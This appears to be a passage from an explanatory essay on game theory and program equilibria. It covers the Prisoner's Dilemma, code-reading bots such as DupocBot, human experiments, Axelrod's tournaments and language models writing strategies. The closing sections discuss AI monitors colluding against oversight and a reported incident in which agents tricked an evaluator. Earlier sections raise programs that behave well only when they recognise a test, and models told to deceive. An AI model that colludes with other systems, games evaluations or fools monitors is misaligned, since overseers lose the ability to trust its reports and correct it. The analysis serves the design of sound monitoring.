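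To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. Row could replace hers with one that defects but gives Column's program the same information. Column's program would still cooperate, and Row would get 5 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every outcome in which a player would gain by changing her own action, which leaves only mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem covers equilibria in which the owners choose their programs without randomising.

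This result would still hold if Column knew the author, age and length of Row's program, and even most of its text. He needs information that changes when the program's action changes. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to Bengt Holmström's principle from the economics of employment, that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it gives information about the worker's effort that the results do not.

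Testing a program from the outside can miss the fact that it will defect. Even if Row's program cooperates in all thousand of Column's test cases, Row may have written it to defect in every other case. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter cheating only if a program cannot tell the tests from the real encounter. They note that people who evaluate AI systems have the same worry, since a system may behave well only when it recognises an evaluation.

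Testing a program deters it from defecting only if it cannot tell the test from the real encounter. Suppose Column runs one test on Row's program and cooperates only if the program cooperated in the test. If the program defects with probability x in both the test and the real encounter, Row's expected payoff is 3 − x − x², which is highest when x is zero, so one test is enough. If the program can recognise the real encounter, it can cooperate in every test, then defect and earn 5, however many tests Column runs. Recursive joint simulation also requires that players cannot tell whether they are simulated, since players who know they are real defect.

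Partial information also weakens the protection DupocBot gave its owner. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version that receives a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs that provably cooperate with it is high enough. With a threshold of 80 percent, it will cooperate when there is a 90 percent chance that the opponent is one of those programs, and in the other 10 percent of cases the opponent may exploit it. More transparency supported more cooperation in their simulations, but they leave open whether it always does, because extra information also changes what the programs react to.

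### When the players are software

Software can show its whole decision procedure, which no person can do, but its owner still has to convince the other side that the program shown is the one that will act. If Row can display DupocBot and run something else, Column cannot detect any of her deviations, even by studying the displayed program carefully.

A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from a file, lets Column check that the file on Row's machine is the one he read, but it does not prove that the machine runs that file. Even if the source code is harmless, the compiler, the program that translates it for the machine, could plant a back door that appears nowhere in the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in 1984.

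The owners can hand both programs to someone they trust, as the two donors did with Cecile. Some processors can also sign a statement of which program they have loaded, so Column has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of Row. In both cases the trusted party deals with many customers and has a reputation to lose, so transparency may still depend on repetition, which it was supposed to replace.

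A program may also consult something outside its own text, such as a file that its owner can change at the last moment. DupocBot can handle this, because it will find a proof that such a program cooperates only if the program would do so whatever the file contained. A large neural network is more difficult because its full description is a long list of numbers. Usually the only practical way to find out what it will do is to run it, which brings back the problem of recognisable tests. Column can still check whether two networks are identical, as CliqueBot would.

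To rule out later edits, the program has to be locked from when Column reads it until it acts, which also stops its owner from fixing mistakes. Repeated play is less sensitive to edits. If Row's new version defects, Column retaliates against her next time, and she bears the loss whichever version caused it. The old version's record becomes a poor guide to the new one, but the threat of retaliation does not depend on predicting her correctly.

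Owners may also have good reason not to show their code. A program that bargains over a house has to contain the highest price its owner will pay, and a seller who reads it will ask for exactly that. Column needs to know what the program will do in this encounter, but the theorem on undetectable deviations suggests that the owner can safely hide any code that cannot affect that. An inspector whom both sides trust could read everything and report only whether the program will cooperate. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a hidden file has some property without revealing the file, although such a proof about a complicated program can take a lot of computation.

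### Weak signals combined with repetition

When inspection is unreliable, players can combine it with repetition. Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, call the two complements rather than substitutes. Their players again commit to codes of conduct, but before play begins each receives a single, unreliable signal of whether the other has chosen the same code.

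The paper's example uses payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. Without false alarms, cooperation in a single round requires the signal to expose a different code with probability d of at least 20 percent. With two rounds, 10 percent is enough. In the two-round code, players use tit-for-tat after a good signal and defect twice after a bad one. The most tempting deviation is to cooperate first and defect in the last round. A player who does this earns 11 instead of 10 if the signal doesn't expose her. If it does, she cooperates with a defector in the first round and earns 1 in total. Deviating raises her expected payoff only when d is below 10 percent.

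In a game of n rounds, with n at least 2, where players use grim trigger after a good signal, the required detection probability is 1/(4n + 2), or about a quarter of 1 percent over 100 rounds. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 2/(2n + 3), or about 1 percent over 100 rounds. Because everyone knows which round is the last, repetition alone would support no cooperation. A single inspection that caught one cheat in a hundred would not support it either. Together they support cooperation in every round, including the last, because the signal can expose a plan to cheat in round 100 before round 1, and the player who planned it then loses the benefits of the whole relationship.

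These figures assume that the signal never falsely accuses an honest player, who would also lose the whole relationship. With the standard payoffs, 100 rounds and a false alarm for one honest player in ten, honest players average about 2.62 a round, and the signal must expose about 20 percent of cheats, compared with 53 percent in a single encounter. An odds ratio of 2.19 happens to give almost exactly this rate, since someone who wrongly distrusts 10 percent of cooperators would distrust about 20 percent of defectors. Reading faces may therefore be far too weak to sustain cooperation between strangers who meet once, but still help sustain it between people who expect a long relationship with a known end.

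Block and Levine's 2015 version proves a more general result for games in which players have only private impressions of each other's actions. The simple strategies for such games are almost equilibria, because a player can gain only a little by departing from them. If there is any chance that a signal reveals her departure from the code, the others can respond with a mild punishment aimed at her. Setting the expected punishment just above the small gain makes the strategies exact equilibria. The theorem requires very patient players, and it keeps the main demand of transparency, that players be committed to the code that produced the signal. Block and Levine also report a result by Block that the signal may arrive during the game instead of before it, but a later signal has to be more reliable.

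Weak signals can also make people report honestly on others. In another of Block and Levine's 2012 examples, people live for three periods. They can give a gift when young, receive one in middle age, and report when old whether their previous partner was generous. Reporting lowers their payoff slightly and the old have nothing left to gain, so ordinarily nobody would report. But the code requires truthful reporting, and someone who plans to skip it may give himself away in middle age to the young person deciding whether to give him a gift. If the signal is informative enough and the loss from reporting is small enough, he does better to be the kind of person who will report.

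## Which of the possible outcomes is reached

Two players may meet often enough, or know enough about each other's programs, for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and still not cooperate. Constant defection is an equilibrium too, and so are one-sided deals such as (4, 1.5). Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, recall that the economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". A theory that allows almost any outcome is little help in predicting what players will do, so we also have to ask which equilibria are easy to reach and look at what people and programs have done.

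### The risk of cooperating first

In a repeated game, a player who wants cooperation has to offer it in the first round, before she knows what the other will do. Suppose Row is choosing between grim trigger and constant defection. She thinks Column will use grim trigger with probability x and will otherwise always defect. Against a constant defector, grim trigger loses her 1 point, because she gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round. Against another grim trigger player, it earns her 3 in every round instead of 5 once and 1 afterwards. Grim trigger is at least as good when

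x ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 0.5, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, x has to be 1, so Row must be certain that Column will play grim trigger. The probability she needs falls to 1/2 at δ = 0.6, 1/5 at δ = 0.75 and 1/17 at δ = 0.9. Game theorists call grim trigger risk-dominant when it is the better choice for a player who thinks the two strategies equally likely, which here requires a δ above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, two players could keep cooperating, but neither has much reason to start unless the other seems likely to cooperate too.

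Programs that read each other avoid this risk. Suppose Row submits DupocBot, which cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. Against a program that always defects, she gets 1, the same as if she always defected herself. Against another DupocBot she gets 3 instead of 1, but against an unconditional cooperator she gets 3 instead of 5. She should therefore submit DupocBot if she expects to meet more DupocBots than unconditional cooperators. If she expects no unconditional cooperators, even a tiny chance of meeting another DupocBot is enough.

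### Experiments with people

Experimenters create a shadow of the future by announcing the probability that the game will continue after each round. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. Raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 percent. In their 1983 follow-up, people cooperated less at 0.895 than at 0.5. But the subjects were playing against an experimenter who followed a fixed strategy they did not know, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

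In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) paid subjects by the point and never matched the same two people for more than one game. Subjects cooperated 9 percent of the time in one-shot games and 38 percent of the time when the continuation probability was 3/4. To test whether people cooperated more simply because the games were longer, Dal Bó also ran games of a fixed length equal to the average length of the uncertain ones. People cooperated less in these games from the first round on, and in the last round they cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games.

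He also compared two payoff tables at a continuation probability of 1/2, both with T at 100 and S at 10. Cooperation is an equilibrium in the first table, where R is 75, P is 45 and the grim-trigger threshold is about 0.45, but not in the second, where R is 65, P is 35 and the threshold is about 0.54. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of cases under the first table and in less than 3 percent under the second. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but 19 percent is still low. This may be because cooperating first is risky. Under the first table, it is worthwhile only if a player is at least 7/8 sure that her partner is using grim trigger.

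Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers and estimated how first-round cooperation depends on the payoffs, the continuation probability and experience. The table applies their estimates to the payoffs that Roth and Murnighan used.

| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for a first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
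| Estimate for a seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for a fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, but people who have played many games respond strongly. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium above δ = 1/3 and grim trigger is risk-dominant above 1/2. At 1/2, experienced players are about evenly divided between cooperating and defecting, as one would expect if the risk of cooperating first determined their choices, although these are fitted values and the match could be a coincidence. Dal Bó and Fréchette worked on the studies that supply 73 percent of the subjects, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

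In an earlier study by the two economists, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, each subject played between 23 and 77 games. Cooperation declined with experience to low levels where it was not an equilibrium, and did not reliably grow even where it was. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from the pooled data that cooperation becomes common only when it is "very robust to strategic uncertainty", meaning doubt about what the other player will do.

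People in these experiments seem to have ignored the lopsided equilibria. Dal Bó displayed a new random number every ten seconds so that players could use it to alternate between outcomes, but he observed that they paid no attention to it.

### Playing a known strategy

If doubt about the other player holds cooperation back, removing it should help. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told 100 students that they were playing against a robot that used grim trigger, and tested whether they understood that strategy. The screen also showed the robot's next move. This is a repeated game with a transparent opponent, so the student faces a simple calculation. With payoffs of 120 for T, 75 for R and 30 for P, she should cooperate in every round if the continuation probability is above 0.5 and never otherwise.

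The students played 24 games each. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76 percent at 0.7. Duffy and colleagues say this is a much stronger response than in experiments where people play each other, so strategic uncertainty seems to matter. Yet about a quarter of first choices at 0.7 were defections, although cooperating throughout was worth 250 points on average and defecting was worth 190.

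Only two of the 100 students played every round optimally. More than half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could not help them because the robot would never cooperate again. Others cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round. Duffy and colleagues call this sniping. The chance that a game would end did not rise as it went on, so sniping lowers a player's expected payoff, but a lucky guess earns the temptation payoff with no punishment. Students who did better on a test of careful reasoning returned to cooperation after defecting less often, but sniped more.

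Sniping makes other experiments harder to interpret. When cooperation between two people breaks down, we usually blame mistrust, but in some cases a player may have defected because they guessed the game was about to end.

### Two tournaments

Axelrod's computer tournaments tested strategies against those that other people submitted. In the first, 14 entries and a program that chose at random played each other for 200 rounds, with the standard payoffs. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points a game. Steady cooperation by both players would have earned each 600. The top eight entries were all programs that never defected first. Axelrod published the results, invited new entries and received 62. In this second tournament, games ended at random so that nobody could plan for the last round. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won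 again.

Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its partner, so it never outscores its partner in a single game. It won Axelrod's tournaments by getting many partners to cooperate, and how well that works depends on who the partners are. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving version, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When someone entered it in the second, it came 24th, because some of the new entries could exploit its slowness to retaliate.

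Axelrod then simulated a series of further tournaments in which each entry's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. One entry that exploited weak programs did well at first, then declined when those programs became rare. Most of the programs that lasted did well with each other.

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which each program could read its opponent's source code. He received 21 entries, some of them quite intricate. The three highest scorers ignored the other program's code and chose their moves at random, and the winner was biased towards defection. Such programs are hard to punish reliably, because an opponent that runs one to predict its move gets only one random sample. The tournament was too small to support strong conclusions, but access to each other's code didn't produce a population that rewarded cooperators.

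### Agreeing on a program

Transparency removes the risk of cooperating first only if the two programs can recognise each other as cooperators. CliqueBots can do this only if their source code is identical, while more flexible programs, such as DupocBot and PrudentBot, can usually recognise each other.

Whether PrudentBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, however, depends on a setting. In Oesterheld's version, PrudentBot accepts an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with at least some chosen probability. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with everyone, defectors included, a fraction ε of the time. If ε is 0.05, a PrudentBot that requires a probability of 0.9 will cooperate with it, but one that requires 0.99 will defect. In the second case, two sensible programs fail to cooperate because one is slightly too strict for the other.

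The owners may also disagree about the terms. Suppose each can submit either a program that insists on getting 4 while the other gets 1.5, or a program that gives way to insisters and otherwise shares equally. Two programs that insist get 1 each, and two that give way get 3 each. Each owner then wants to insist if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will insist. If neither can tell which to expect, there is an equilibrium in which each insists with probability 2/3. Both then insist in four games out of nine, and each owner averages only 2 points.

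An owner can avoid exploitation by submitting a program that shares equally with any program willing to do the same and defects against those that insist on more. DupocBot does this, because it cannot prove that a program will cooperate if that program sometimes defects. Two DupocBots get 3 each, and neither owner gains by switching to a program that insists on more. But someone who meets such a program gets 1 by refusing and 1.5 by giving way, so refusing is worthwhile only if it discourages people from insisting. Grim trigger players who accept nothing less than steady cooperation are in the same position. Strangers in a symmetrical game may settle on equal shares because they have no way of deciding who should get more, but that reason disappears if one is richer, better known or able to commit first.

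### Populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues examined which program equilibria a population would reach, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a library of eight programs, some of them from the 2013 tournament. One program always cooperates and one always defects. DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs. The other four run the opponent against simple test programs. For example, TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does to an unconditional cooperator, although the game lasts only one round.

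The equilibria of this game fall into three groups, which differ in how often both players cooperate:

| Probability of mutual cooperation | Each player's payoff | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator |
| 11/18 | 1.5 | The unconditional cooperator (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) |
| 0 | 0 | The unconditional defector, alone or mixed with OBot |

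OBot and EBot are two of the programs that run tests. OBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Roughly, EBot looks for programs that would cooperate with the cooperator and defect against the defector.

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, because it deters defection. In a population of only DupocBots and unconditional cooperators, a defector earns 3 from each unconditional cooperator and nothing from each DupocBot, while everyone else earns 2. Defectors therefore stay out only if at least a third of the population are DupocBots. Adding TitForTatBots, which also resist unconditional defectors, lowers the required share of DupocBots to as little as a ninth.

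Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which group a population would reach. In this model, a program's share grows whenever it earns more than average. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator all survived.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium here, but a fragile one. A DupocBot earns 0 against a defector, as defectors do against each other, but 2 against another DupocBot. A few DupocBots among defectors therefore increase their share, though slowly at first. In a repeated game, by contrast, a few tit-for-tat players can gain on constant defectors only if they meet each other more often than they would by chance.

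### What the simulations depend on

The result changes somewhat with the library. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs. Every population again reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, and 97.5 percent did with ten. The ten-program library includes a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. Against this program, a defector earns 3 points and DupocBot earns nothing, so defectors persist when DupocBots are rare. The twelve-program library includes a second proof-based program whose text differs from DupocBot's, so the discriminating program cooperates with it, and cooperation recovers fully.

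The unsolved question about proof length that affects PrudentBot also affects how DupocBot plays against DBot, another member of the library. DBot cooperates with programs that would defect against an unconditional defector, so it cooperates with DupocBot. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that its own search for a proof would fail against a defector, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the length limit of the search. If it fits, both programs cooperate; otherwise DupocBot defects and takes 3 points from DBot. The same question arises with EBot. The main results assume that the proof does not fit. Under the opposite assumption, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear and 95.9 percent of populations reach full cooperation, while the rest are still defecting when the simulation ends.

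The bigger assumption is that DupocBot already exists. Replicator dynamics can make a program more common but cannot produce a new one. In the experiments with neural networks that saw only how similar they were to each other, networks that only learned best responses to each other ended up defecting every time.

Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a list of possible opponents and their probabilities, as they had with their partly informed version of DupocBot. They call a program's cut-off for cooperating its caution. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

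The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation appeared, for signals based on behaviour and for those based on source code structure.

| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Source code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information, and completely cautious ones need to know exactly whom they face. The jumps are sharp partly because all the programs use the same cut-off and so change their behaviour together. With people or firms whose caution varies, cooperation would probably rise more gradually. The single threshold also depends on whether the disputed proofs fit within the length limit. If they do, the more cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between where they can't.

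### Language models as players

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read them. They collected 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. Models have improved since, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do. But the question is easier than the one a player faces, because the answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator, although only tit-for-tat would punish a defector.

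Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, play each other. In each of ten matches, each copy wrote a program to play ten rounds with the standard payoffs. Each copy could see its opponent's program from the previous match, and the programs could read each other's current code while they played. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

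The players could use both mechanisms but came to rely on repetition. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, as the models replaced the code-reading parts with variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. Deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and all three types of player generally did best when paired with a cooperative opponent.

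Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs of the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on where it started. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point. These results are much less encouraging than those from the eight-program library, but they come from ten runs per pairing with a single model. The labels also describe the models' instructions, not their behaviour, so a "deceptive" population might still cooperate a good deal.

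Every game lasted ten rounds, so the experiment cannot show whether language models respond to δ as experienced people do. The fixed length also makes the success of tit-for-tat variants more surprising, since a player who reasoned backwards from round 10 would defect in every round.

### Cooperation against a third party

Cooperation between the players can be bad for others. The prosecutor in Tucker's story wants the prisoners to defect, and so do the customers of a cartel. Duclaux and colleagues have in mind a similar case in AI safety. Some proposals rely on AI systems to check one another, for example by having one monitor another's work or by having two argue opposite sides before a judge. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both would rather that neither reports than that both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion that defeats the purpose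 of the monitoring.

On this reading, the simulations imply that a designer should keep AI monitors from learning much about each other. In the example with a caution of 0.8, transparency would have to stay below 0.48. That exact figure comes from a toy model with eight programs, but it is plausible that less transparency makes coordination harder. This is uncomfortable, because the openness that lets people inspect AI systems could also help the systems coordinate.

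Duclaux and colleagues motivate their work with reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to those reports, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Neither mechanism easily explains why an agent would end its own run for others. Nobody could reward the agent afterward, and no program equilibrium gives a player less than she could get by refusing. The agents may have shared a goal, in which case they were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

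Hiding monitors' code from each other is not enough to prevent collusion if the same monitors keep meeting. Inspection combined with grim trigger can sustain collusion when (1 − δ)(1 − d) ≤ 1/2, so a designer who gets d down to 0.2 must still keep δ below 0.375. A pair of monitors can then meet no more than about 1.6 times on average. The designer would have to change the pairings after almost every task, and even that would fail if monitors could look up how a new partner had treated others.
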